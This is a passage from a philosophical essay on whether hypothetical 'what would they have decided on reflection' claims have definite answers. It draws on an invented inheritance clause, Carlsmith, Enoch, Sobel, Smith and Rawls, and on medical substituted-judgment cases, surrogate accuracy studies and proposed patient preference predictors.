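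The pessimist's evidence about philosophers and juries mostly concerns disagreement between different people. There can still be a fact about what each person would conclude, even if reflection would lead one philosopher to accept the doctrine and another to reject it. The evidence about order is more worrying, because it shows that many individuals could have reached either conclusion. But we can't infer much from 98 seconds of reflection about what someone would conclude after ten years. Nor can we assume that longer reflection would remove the effect of order, since someone who settles on an answer in the first two minutes may spend the next ten years defending it.

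We can be more confident about questions on which people give the same answer whatever comes before. Nearly everyone condemns the doctor in Transplant. Ratings of Push were on the bad side of the scale in either order, and separate juries mostly agreed about which defendants had behaved badly. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) suggests that order affects judgments only of actions people normally accept, and only when those actions come straight after a case people find unacceptable. "Only" seems too strong, because ratings of Push also moved slightly in the later experiment, though ratings of Switch moved about three times as far.

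Agreement alone, such as that among the citizens of Boulder, isn't enough. A group may agree only because its members share a background or have all heard the same remark. Agreement is better evidence when people start from different views and consider the facts in different orders. The settlers would very probably pass this test. Nobody has tried the test with a hive, but people's answers could easily depend on whether they heard first about the separate bodies or the shared memory, as their answers about Switch depend on whether they have just thought about pushing someone.

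## If the answer depends on the procedure, is it arbitrary?

Suppose the stewards announce that Ada and Ben would have turned the hive away. The hive then learns that the stewards had imagined the pair reading the letter, and would have announced the opposite if they had imagined the trader's dinner instead. The members would probably call the verdict arbitrary, which could mean either of two things.

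They could mean that the clause doesn't specify which procedure to use. "With full information and after reflection" fits the dinner and the letter equally well, so the stewards must have picked one themselves. A drafter could meet this complaint by adding detail. If the clause had specified that Ada and Ben were to read the twelve reports in alphabetical order, discuss them for thirty evenings and then write down their conclusion, and if chance played no part, there might be a definite answer. But the members could still ask why alphabetical order should have any bearing on whether they are persons. They would then be complaining that the result, though definite, gives nobody a reason to accept it. More detail makes this complaint worse, because each new detail could just as well have been different.

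Joe Carlsmith discusses both problems in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), an essay on the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. That view had been roughly his best guess about ethics, but he came to doubt that idealization could provide an authoritative standard.

### Galaxy Joe and the novel

Carlsmith starts with a robot whose only goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular place in its software. We could make the robot much cleverer and better informed, then check that place to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. Human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and moods rather than recorded in one place, and idealization is meant to sort them out. On this view, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't require it to leave their values unchanged. But a blow to the head can also change what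 someone values, and we need some way to exclude changes of that kind.

Full information may be a less safe choice than it seems. Carlsmith thinks that someone who had it would be more like a god than a well-read human, and he imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that the actual Joe lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness but doubts that it is conscious. The actual Joe could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Joe can't see, or he may have become an alien.

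In another example, an altruist learns that a certain novel turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or mistakes in logic. He now thinks of it as brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had opened his eyes. It is unclear whether his idealized self should have read it. One test for brainwashing is whether the method would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who can persuade people of anything. By this test the novel isn't brainwashing, because its effect depends on its content. But by the same test, people are brainwashed when they grow attached to whichever town they grew up in, and we don't call that brainwashing.

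The stewards could face the same problem. Suppose a member of the hive has written an accurate memoir, and it convinces most of its readers that only beings who share their memories are fully persons. The stewards would have to decide whether the fully informed Ada has read it. Knowing that she would have been glad to have read it wouldn't help them decide.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Carlsmith considers choosing the procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by their idealized attitudes.

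Full information is Carlsmith's best candidate for a procedure that suits everyone, whatever they think of it. Alfred, for example, wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. Full information would correct his mistake. But few cases are this easy. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two. More facts won't settle which of these opinions he should give up. Carlsmith argues that if people can't learn what to want for its own sake from what they know now, they couldn't learn it from complete knowledge either.

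So the procedure needs further instructions, such as how much weight to give to simple principles. In physics, we favor simple theories because they are often true, but that reason doesn't apply to value if there is no independent truth about it. The facts also don't settle whether people should reflect with empathy, or in a calm mood rather than an excited one. Anyone who adds such requirements is adding their own view of what matters. A steward who imagines Ada reflecting "with compassion" is more likely to conclude that she would accept the hive than one who imagines her "free of sentiment."

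The stewards could instead base the procedure on Ada's actual attitudes to reflection. If she always slept on hard questions and then talked them over with Ben, they could imagine her doing so here. But people's attitudes to reflection conflict, like their other attitudes. Ada may trust her first impressions of strangers and distrust her first thoughts about principles, and the hive's case involves both. Telling her to resolve this conflict by the best procedure would not help. Carlsmith compares that to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it by the best method.

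It is also unclear why Ada's attitudes to reflection should overrule all her others. If the procedure she trusts would make her give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably decide that she was wrong to trust it. But if her attitudes determine the procedure, she can't be wrong about it, because there is nothing else to judge it by. On that view, if Ben had wanted to close every question after one evening, before reading most of the reports, the stewards would have had no grounds to object.

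Replying that Ben wouldn't want to do this if he had thought about it more is circular, because it chooses the procedure by his idealized attitudes, and we first need to know how to idealize him. We could avoid the circularity by accepting any procedure that people approve of after going through it. Carlsmith objects that too many procedures would pass this test. The egoist is glad to have read the novel. An ordinary person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful to the brainwasher, because they now make many more paperclips.

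One reader of the essay suggested that the person take small steps and approve each one beforehand, and Carlsmith agreed that this would be a reasonable procedure to defer to. It rules out the blow to the head, and it lets the altruist refuse to open the novel. But Ada might have been equally happy to hear the trader first or read the letter first. She can then approve every step on both routes, and the two routes may still lead to opposite conclusions.

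Idealized reflection also has no natural stopping point. Suppose the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step. Carlsmith doesn't see why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, and says it feels like a game of naming the largest number. Real people can stop reflecting when further checking isn't worth the trouble. Stopping is harder to justify if the result is meant to define what is valuable, because a longer check might have revealed a mistake.

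### Enoch's challenge

If the procedure matters this much, why use an idealized judgment at all? Enoch (2005) pressed this question in *Why idealize?* with the example of a watch. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and the new battery would be pointless. Similarly, giving a judge better information makes sense if there is an independent truth for the judge to find. But many philosophers hold that things are good for a person because an idealized version of that person would want them. They deny that there is such an independent truth, so they need another reason to prefer idealized desires to actual ones.

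Defenders of idealization could say that idealized desires match our opinions about what is good for people much better than actual desires do. Enoch finds this ad hoc, since one could devise many theories to produce the answers one wants. Defenders could also point out that people who aren't sure what to want usually look for more information. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value. But he accepts that his challenge has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary thinking about value.

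The strength of the challenge to the stewards depends on whether there is an independent truth about who is a person. If there is, it makes sense to improve Ada and Ben's judgment, and the stewards should imagine whichever order of reports is most likely to lead the two of them to the truth. But then it might be better to consult wiser people. If there is no such truth, the stewards need to explain why a better-informed Ada should have more authority than the Ada who signed.

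Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that requiring full information is not arbitrary, because accurate information lets people want, or not want, a thing as it really is. A woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel compares the requirement to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have people cleanse their palates, make sure they are equally hungry for each flavour, and vary the order, all without knowing or caring which flavour will win. These precautions help people find out what each flavour is like, and there is a fact about that even if there is no independent fact about which is best. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, because it is so hard to know what a fully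 informed person would want. Enoch replies to him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel seems to be right about information. If Ada imagines the hive as a swarm of insects, her opinion isn't really about the hive. But this reasoning justifies only changes that give her a more accurate picture. It doesn't help the stewards decide whether to imagine her as more compassionate, or which of two conflicting principles she should keep. Similarly, if someone's choice still depends on the order after every precaution, the ice cream test hasn't identified a favourite.

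In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen thinks Sobel's reply can't be extended to moral or aesthetic value. He offers a broader one, based on David Hume and Adam Smith, that doesn't assume an independent truth. People who act on their first reactions get into trouble by their own standards. They quarrel with their neighbours, ruin their health or end up with garish wallpaper. So they learn to rely on reactions they have in better conditions, and the kind of trouble determines which conditions are better. They need the view of an informed and impartial spectator to avoid conflict with others, an experienced critic to enjoy art, and a well-informed advisor to look after their own interests.

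On Kauppinen's approach, the stewards can choose a procedure by asking what problem the clause was meant to solve. The approach also suggests that they should stop checking once it no longer helps with that problem. But if the clause was meant to prevent conflict between strangers, any impartial spectator would do, even though Ada and Ben asked for their own conclusion. Kauppinen also allows that ideal critics may disagree, as when a young woman is excited by something that an old man finds annoying. So having a good reason to idealize people doesn't guarantee that they will all reach the same result.

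In a talk on this debate, Dorsey argued that both sides have overlooked how many different roles idealization can play. He thinks theories that base a person's good on their attitudes must idealize those attitudes, but not in the way most supporters of these theories think.

### If all good reasoners would agree

Using alphabetical order wouldn't matter if everyone who reflected well reached the same conclusion in any order. Michael Smith relied on this kind of agreement in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, which he reconsiders thirty years later (Smith, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*). Two people can have well-informed and consistent desires that differ only because they started out wanting different things. Smith thought such desires were too arbitrary to justify what anyone does. In his view, a desire could justify an action only if every possible being would share it after reasoning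 well. Agreement among actual people wasn't enough because it could be accidental. Everyone alive might happen to want only pleasure, for example, when they could easily have all wanted something else.

Sobel (1999) objected in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that arbitrary desires often give people reasons. A person could be perfectly rational without preferring chocolate ice cream, but someone who prefers it has a reason to choose it. If nobody has any reasons unless the desires of all rational beings converge, then without convergence nobody has a reason even to avoid pain.

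Smith tried to allow for tastes by treating them as part of a person's circumstances. Everyone could then agree that a person who prefers wine to beer has a reason to go to a good wine bar. Sobel replied that people would also have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes. Some people dress fashionably only because they like to, while others want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about it.

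There was also little evidence that everyone would agree. Smith was encouraged by how often moral argument ends in agreement, but Sobel pointed out that the people who came to agree often had the same upbringing and moral vocabulary, relied on religious authority, or were in no position to object.

Smith now accepts that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them, and they end up with opposing moral theories. We can't rescue the argument by saying that at least one of them started from bad premises, if "bad" means leading away from the truth, because convergence was supposed to establish what the truth is. In 1994, Smith blamed failures to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that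 he couldn't explain what these were without assuming which conclusions were correct.

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Agents have desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them, and some are more reliable than others at doing what they have reason to do. An agent can fail because its later desires conflict with its present ones, or because other agents interfere. Smith argues that ideal agents would therefore all want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone who does so. In a later chapter in *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) supports two moral principles that must be weighed against each other. Even if he is right, Ada could want to help every agent and interfere with none without knowing whether the hive contained forty agents or one.

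It is enough for the stewards if Ada and Ben would have reached the same conclusion by every reasonable procedure, even if some possible beings would disagree. Ada and Ben probably would have done so about the settlers, but probably not about the hive.

Carlsmith adds that convergence may not be reassuring. Perhaps everyone who learns enough eventually encounters something that takes over their mind, like the egoist novel, whichever route they take. They would all agree, but we might not want to follow them.

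### Fair bets

Some procedures make their results acceptable even though the results could easily have been different. Rawls explained this by comparing three cases. When people share a cake, the standard for the result is equal shares, and they can reliably meet it by having whoever cuts the cake take the last slice. A criminal trial also has a standard, which is to convict all and only the guilty, but it sometimes fails. Gambling has no such standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final division of the money is fair, whoever wins. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. The University of Groningen's *Rawls on procedures* likewise defines a pure procedure as one whose outcome is correct, whatever it is, if people followed the procedure correctly.

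The order of a shuffled pack of cards is as arbitrary as the alphabet, but someone who loses a fair game has no grounds for complaint. This doesn't answer the hive's second complaint, because, as Rawls adds, a fair procedure makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out. Suppose Ben could have won Ada's house in a fair card game that they never played. The house would still be Ada's even if we somehow knew that Ben would have won. Losing it would have been fair because she had agreed to play and then lost, but she did neither.

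The clause is about reflection that never took place, so it can't get its authority in this way. Rawls's theory also relies on an agreement that nobody ever made, between people who don't know their own place in society. But he describes these people as so alike in what they know and want that the same arguments would convince them all, so we can try to work out what they would agree to by considering the arguments. Ada and Ben, however, have their own tempers and histories, and may respond differently to the same argument depending on when they hear it.

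The stewards could carry out some procedure themselves, which would at least give them a real result. But that result wouldn't be Ada and Ben's, and the hive never agreed to accept it. If there is an independent truth about who is a person, the comparison with gambling also fails, because the decision is more like a trial. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, and the conviction doesn't make that person guilty.

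### What Ada and Ben chose

Carlsmith thinks that people can give a procedure authority by choosing to defer to it. He imagines someone who believes they should do whatever they would do with full information, and who then acquires that information. Following this rule now means doing whatever they would do in their current situation, which doesn't help them until they make up their mind. So at some point they have to create a standard by choosing rather than look for one to follow. Carlsmith thinks choices like this are necessary throughout reflection, which brings his view closer to existentialism than many people who favour idealization would expect. When a friend was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that he could reject that self.

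People can also defer more to some procedures than to others. Carlsmith imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but isn't much cleverer than he is. He would trust its advice a lot. If it made copies of itself, altered its mind and built a civilization, he would trust it at first, but less and less as it became harder to understand.

Ada and Ben also chose to defer to a procedure. The region was theirs, and owners may give away their property by a rule that has no deeper justification, such as "whoever lands first after midsummer gets it". If they had specified alphabetical order and thirty evenings, the hive's members could have called the rule silly, but a rule that Ada and Ben didn't make would have given them no better claim to the region. So the pair's choice partly answers the complaint that the result has no authority over anybody. But it gives no authority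 to details they didn't choose. If the dinner and the letter both fit the clause and a steward picks the letter, the steward, rather than the pair, has decided to turn the hive away.

The stewards might ask which details Ada and Ben would have chosen if they had been told the clause was incomplete. Sometimes this would be easy to answer, since they would surely have ruled out reflection that lasted thirty seconds or involved a head injury. But whether they would have preferred the dinner or the letter is another question about what they would have concluded on reflection, and it may have no answer either.

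Carlsmith can stop trusting a procedure when he sees where it is leading, but Ada and Ben are dead and can't object if their idealized selves turn into something like Galaxy Joe. The stewards therefore have a reason to stay close to ways of reflecting that the pair would have recognized. Ada and Ben's authority is also limited to the region. They could decide that the hive won't have the region, but they couldn't decide whether the hive's members are persons. If the stewards owe all persons safe passage, for example, a clause about land can't justify refusing it to the hive.

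### Vague at the edges

The clause is vague about what counts as reflection. An afternoon may be too short and a century alone in a cave too strange, but there is no exact cutoff for either. Carlsmith notes that vagueness like this is often harmless, since some people are definitely bald even though nobody can say exactly who qualifies. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but he is confident that hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. He can therefore say that doing so would be a mistake for him without deciding which idealized self is the right one.

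In the same way, the stewards can admit the settlers without deciding exactly what counts as reflection. This is supervaluation applied to procedures instead of closest worlds.

With the hive, even ordinary procedures disagree, not just borderline ones. Hearing news over dinner and reading it in a letter are both ordinary ways to learn something, so the stewards couldn't exclude either one by defining "reflection" more precisely. They might try to follow the majority of procedures, since Carlsmith suggests that it may matter which way most of his idealized selves go. But they would first have to decide what counts as one procedure. If they count the dinner once, it ties with the letter, but if they count a hundred versions of it, distinguished by who speaks first and what the trader mentions next, the dinners far outnumber the letter.

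## What has medicine learned from asking what a patient would have decided?

Hospitals and courts have long used a rule much like Ada and Ben's clause. In 1979 Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, had a routine hernia operation. His heart stopped, and although doctors restarted it, the lack of oxygen caused massive brain damage that left him in a vegetative state on a respirator. He had left no written instructions. Father Eichner, a close friend and the director of the order, asked a court for authority to have the respirator removed. The trial judge agreed because he concluded that Fox would have ordered this himself if he had been competent, meaning able to understand and make the decision.

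The judge was applying the substituted judgment standard. It requires a surrogate, the person who decides on a patient's behalf, to make the decision the patient would have made if competent. The standard has the same form as the clause but demands less, since it doesn't mention full information or long reflection. Philosophers, judges and psychologists have all had a chance to find out where it fails.

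The substituted judgment standard, which asks what a patient would have decided, began as a rule about money. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces it to English cases of the early nineteenth century. Courts could spend the property of people who had lost their reason only for their own benefit, so they couldn't help needy relatives even when the owner would clearly have wanted to. Judges avoided this restriction by asking what the owner would have done. According to *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007), some judges asked what "any reasonable lunatic" would have done, which required hardly any evidence about the owner, while others asked about the particular person. American courts later applied the standard to medical treatment.

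### Would Brother Fox have been awake?

Fox had once discussed the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a similar condition, and had agreed with Pope Pius XII that doctors may withdraw a respirator only if the patient is "deeply unconscious" and "completely hopeless". In 1983 the philosopher Edward Wierenga argued that this opinion undermined the judge's reasoning. If Fox had been competent, he would have been conscious. By his own standard, it would then have been wrong to remove his respirator, so he would have refused to let doctors remove it. Phillips and Wendler describe a simpler case of the same kind. A healthy person wouldn't take medicine for a stroke, but that is no reason to withhold it from someone who has had one.

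The chief justice in Quinlan's case had imagined a more specific situation, in which she became "miraculously lucid for an interval", understood her condition and knew that she would soon relapse. Wierenga didn't think this would help with Fox. A man woken by a miracle might beg his doctors to leave the respirator on, hoping to stay awake or to be woken by another miracle, and Fox had never said what should happen to patients who wake up.

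In *Interpreting Surrogate Consent using Counterfactuals*, Barnbaum (1999) proposed solving this problem by looking at the closest possible world where the patient can consent, and asking whether the patient there consents to the treatment *in the actual world*. An awake Fox in that world can then decide about the unconscious Fox in ours. Railton avoided the conditional fallacy in much the same way, by asking what a better-informed person would want for their actual self.

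Nagasawa, in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*, accepts the idea but finds Barnbaum's formula incomplete, because it gives a necessary condition for valid consent but not a sufficient one. He adds that the surrogate must have legal authority, and says the two conditions together are sufficient. He also considers the worry that it is odd for someone in one world to approve of events in another. To avoid this, we could ask whether the patient, if competent, would believe that ending treatment would be best for them if they were in their actual condition.

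The judge was right about Fox on either version. But Fox's case is easy once we have specified the hypothetical situation, because he had told people what he thought about patients in his condition. As with Ada and the settlers, the claim about what he would have decided is mostly an indirect description of an opinion he really held.

### A man who had never made a decision

John Storar was 52 and had a mental age of about 18 months. He had terminal bladder cancer and needed frequent blood transfusions. His mother, who visited him almost every day, asked a court to stop them. The trial judge agreed with her that Storar would have preferred this if he could have decided. New York's highest court later called it unrealistic to ask what he would have wanted, and quoted an expert who compared this to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer.

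Nagasawa gives three reasons why Barnbaum's repair doesn't help here:

- We have no idea what the closest world where Storar is competent is like. We can't say which facts about him would differ, or even whether the laws of nature would.
- Storar had never made a reasoned decision, so we have nothing from which to infer what he would choose.
- Two worlds might be equally close, with Storar agreeing to stop the transfusions in one and refusing in the other.

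Competent people disagreed about the case, so we can't assume that every competent person would have stopped the transfusions. Even if the average person would have stopped them, we have no reason to think a competent Storar would have been average. Nagasawa concludes that the standard fails for everyone who has never been competent, including babies and small children.

His first two reasons show that nobody could discover what Storar would have decided. Only the third suggests that there may be no fact to discover, and it doesn't depend on Storar's never having been competent. A patient who led an ordinary life but never thought about transfusions could also accept them in one of the closest worlds and refuse them in another, just as Ada and Ben do with the hive. So Nagasawa's line between people who were once competent and people who never were marks the limit of our evidence, but there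 may be no fact about what even some once-competent patients would have decided.

A surrogate may not notice when this happens, because we tend to interpret counterfactuals charitably. When someone says Caesar would have used catapults in Korea, we look for a way of imagining Caesar that makes it true. Suppose a man's son says his father would have wanted treatment to stop, and mentions how much he hated depending on others. The man's daughter says he would have wanted it to continue, and mentions that he never gave up on anything. Each claim sounds right when we hear it with its explanation. If doctors accept whichever claim they hear, the standard doesn't constrain the surrogate.

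Many people would use another rule for hard cases, such as doing what is in the patient's best interests. Nagasawa points out that the difficulty remains, because the two rules can require opposite decisions, and we then have to know whether substituted judgment can settle the case.

### Which version of the patient?

*What the patient would have decided* (Broström, Johansson and Nielsen, 2007) argues that the standard is incomplete even for patients who were competent all their lives. A surrogate who imagines that the patient is competent must still settle how competent they are, what they believe and value, what mood they are in, and the circumstances in which they decide. "If competent" doesn't specify which choices to make about these things, and different choices could lead to different decisions.

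Suppose Clara, a retired conductor, is unconscious after a stroke. An operation might save her life but would probably leave her unable to speak. Her son has to decide. The table shows how four of the readings that Broström and colleagues discuss apply to her case.

| The Clara we imagine | What she is like | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clara when she was last competent | Exhausted, a week after her husband's funeral | Refuses |
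| Clara at the height of her powers | Forty-five, and sure she can overcome anything | Accepts |
| Clara as she characteristically was | Inclined to follow her doctor's advice | Depends on the doctor |
| Clara in favourable conditions | Calm, well informed and under no pressure | Depends on what she learns and how she takes it |

There might be a definite fact about what Clara would have decided a week after the funeral, and another about what she would have decided at forty-five. Her son still wouldn't know what to do, because the standard doesn't specify which decision he should follow. The court that imagined Karen Quinlan understanding her condition left a similar gap, because it didn't specify how much she would know. After the doctors disconnected her respirator, she began to breathe unaided and lived for years. She would not have expected this if she knew only what her doctors knew,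 and she might have decided differently if she had known it would happen.

Broström holds that defenders of the standard must choose one of these readings or explain why they don't need to, and that they should base their answer on the moral reason for using the standard. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, make a related objection to repairs that use possible worlds. Such repairs may solve Wierenga's problem, but their proponents have paid too little attention to why a patient's hypothetical decision should matter. Until we know why it matters, we can't tell which possible worlds to consider.

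The usual reason for asking what a patient would have decided is autonomy, a person's right to decide for themselves. Broström doubts that this right covers decisions nobody made. We let competent people choose partly because they usually know their own interests best, because choosing freely is valuable, and because they can then be accountable for the result. An unconscious patient doesn't choose anything, even if a surrogate correctly guesses what she would have chosen.

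Broström proposes that a surrogate who asks what the patient would have decided shows respect for the patient as someone with their own point of view. On this account, we can reject disrespectful readings, such as imagining Clara at her most confused, without specifying every detail. Surrogates must sincerely try to get the answer right, but a mistake does no moral harm in itself. Broström finds this more convincing for patients in a permanent vegetative state than for patients who will recover. Ada and Ben's stewards could hardly accept this account. The hive stands to lose a region, so it will want to know whether their answer is correct, however much respect they show the pair by puzzling over their letters.

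### The life a patient valued

Phillips and Wendler try to keep the connection with autonomy without using what the patient would have decided as the standard. They think a surrogate should choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued while competent. What the patient would have decided is usually good evidence of which choice does that.

A patient's values can support a different decision from the one she would have made. An unconscious patient who always refused needles may need antibiotics through a drip. If she refused needles because her religion forbids piercing the body, the surrogate should refuse the drip. If she refused them out of a fear that she regretted and thought baseless, the surrogate should accept it, although she would have said no. Another patient loved his family, but under stress he made medical decisions without considering them and apologized afterwards.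 Phillips and Wendler think his surrogate should consider the family, because copying a mistake the patient would have made does not respect him.

With this approach, surrogates ask what the patient actually valued instead of what the patient would have chosen in another possible world. It also allows for more than one right answer. A person's values seldom determine which of five favourite restaurants to visit, and Phillips and Wendler think medical choices are often like that. Once the patient can no longer choose, there is no point in predicting which of several equally suitable options they would have picked. A surrogate who accepts this may feel less guilty about not knowing.

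In practice, surrogates will often consult the same memories and reach the same decision as before. The approach makes the most difference when a patient regretted their habits. It helps less when the patient valued two things that now conflict and never had to rank them. If Clara valued both music and conversation, and the operation would save one but sacrifice the other, we may be tempted to ask which she would have chosen, which is again a counterfactual question.

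In *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, the subject of an editorial by Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), Daniel Brudney argues that even a clear answer can matter more for one patient than for another. He compares a lifelong, devout Jehovah's Witness with a recent and half-hearted convert who has belonged to several religions. Both would refuse a blood transfusion. Brudney thinks this nearly settles the matter for the first patient but may carry little weight for the second. He considers how long a person had held their values, how well those values fitted together, and how much the person had reflected on them and was committed to them. If he is right, someone who discovers what a patient would have decided still has to ask how much it should count. The same is true of Ada. A conclusion that grew out of her lifelong convictions would have a better claim to be hers than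 one that depended on which report she read first.

### How often are surrogates right?

Because researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, they usually describe an imaginary illness to people who are still competent and ask which treatments they would choose. Separately, they ask each person's likely surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, according to the best-known overall figure, which *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* quotes from a systematic review. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's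 wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies with agreement rates from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. In one of the studies it includes, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, and in another, so were surrogates who had listened to the patient talk about their values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' own values seemed to affect what they recommended for patients with dementia.

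A high percentage can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, which used imaginary strokes, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5 per cent of the time. In the first scenario, about a drug that dissolves clots, agreement was 96 per cent. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who ignored the patient and always said yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Only five patients refused the drug, and their surrogates predicted this for just one of them. The researchers therefore also reported kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

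kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Since 195 of the surrogates also said yes, we would expect them to agree with the patients by chance about 95.1 per cent of the time. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be agreement no better than chance. In the fourth scenario, kappa was slightly below zero.

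Broström objects that such studies don't test substituted judgment, because they measure whether a surrogate can predict what a competent person says about an imaginary illness. The standard concerns what an ill person would decide if competent, possibly with better information and more thought than people give to a questionnaire. On the reading that puts Clara in favourable conditions, her son could fail to predict her answers on a form and still know what she would have decided. Johansson and Broström again argue in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment* (2014) that the empirical findings give no reason to abandon the standard.

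They are right that a prediction can be wrong about what a patient would say today and still be right about what the patient would say after careful reflection. But if surrogates often can't predict the first, we need some reason to think they can predict the second, and the studies don't supply one. A patient's own answer can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review suggesting that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences in unpredictable ways, so a surrogate who correctly predicts a patient's answer now may be wrong about it a few months later.

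### Letting a computer predict

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer-based tool called the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use survey data on how people's choices vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion to estimate what a particular patient would have chosen. Critics objected that this bases the decision on what other people want.

In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a large language model further on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records or questionnaire answers. Its predictions could then differ from the survey results. If most young women in a patient's condition would refuse a feeding tube, but her own writing suggested she would want one, the model could predict that she would accept it. Earp and colleagues also want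 the model to predict how patients would like others to decide for them. Some people care more about having their family decide than about the accuracy of the decision, although one survey found that only about 22 per cent still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working predictor that uses machine learning, built from a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland. Starke and colleagues tested each model on people whose answers it had not been trained on, and report an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, which is about as good as human surrogates or slightly better. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign for the predictor they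 have proposed but not yet finished building.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* disputes the value of the personalized patient preference predictor (P4). One reason for doubt is that if a patient wrote down what she wanted in this situation, somebody can read it. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model may have to fall back on what people like her usually want. This leaves out cases where a patient's remarks about a friend's illness or her own earlier treatment bear on the decision without settling it. A model that could search thousands of messages for such remarks would be useful even if it made no prediction.

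Designers also have to decide what the program should predict. In a BMJ blog post about a planned tool for resuscitation decisions, the developers say they could train it to predict the instruction that patients actually had on file, the one they would have wanted, or the one they would probably have agreed on with their doctor. This is the same problem as Clara's four versions. More data won't solve it, because the designers must choose what to predict before they can know which data to collect.

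### A fact or a probability?

Suppose a predictor finds that 100 unconscious patients each had a 70 per cent chance of accepting a treatment. This could be true in either of two situations:

- Every patient had a settled answer. Seventy would have accepted and thirty would have refused, but the predictor can't tell which patients are which.
- No patient had a settled answer. Each would have accepted in 70 per cent of the equally reasonable ways of putting the question to them.

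If we had asked all 100 patients while they were competent, we would have expected about seventy to accept in either situation. A predictor that always guessed "accept" would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Better data about the patients could raise accuracy to 100 per cent in the first situation, but no amount of data could raise it in the second, because there is nothing more to find. So we can't tell from the 70.6 per cent that Starke and colleagues report how many of the mistakes are about facts the models missed. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that human surrogates may already be about as accurate as anyone can be, and point out that the only way to test this is to build a predictor and compare.

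Asking patients twice would help to distinguish the two situations. Suppose they forget their first answer and nothing else about them changes. Patients with settled answers would always repeat them, but patients who each had a 70 per cent chance of giving one answer and a 30 per cent chance of giving the other would repeat themselves only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Real patients seem to fall somewhere between these extremes, but we can't calculate exactly where, because those who answer differently later may have changed their minds for good reasons.

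Earp and colleagues discuss this mainly as a problem about knowledge. In their 2026 paper, they say that no one can know for sure whether a decision matches what the patient would have wanted, and they recommend using the best available approximation. That is good advice if the patient had a settled answer. If she didn't, a 70 per cent probability that she would have accepted isn't an approximation to a hidden yes or no, and anyone who rounds it up to "she would have accepted" is claiming something that was never true of her. A family may still find the figure useful, provided they don't mistake it for her decision.

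The stewards could train a model on Ada's letters, holding back those in which she judged some group of newcomers, and then test whether it predicted her verdicts. But she never judged a hive, so they couldn't test the model's prediction about one this way. Success with the other newcomers would show only that the model had learned the views she already held.

The model's answer might also depend on how the stewards worded the question, because language models are sensitive to wording. Earp and colleagues hope to reduce this sensitivity with methods such as combining the answers to several versions of a question. For a patient with a settled view, that removes an error. But if Ada herself would have given one answer to the trader and another to the letter, a model that changed its answer with the wording might be representing her correctly, and combining the answers would lose that information.

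## What can be done when there is no single answer?

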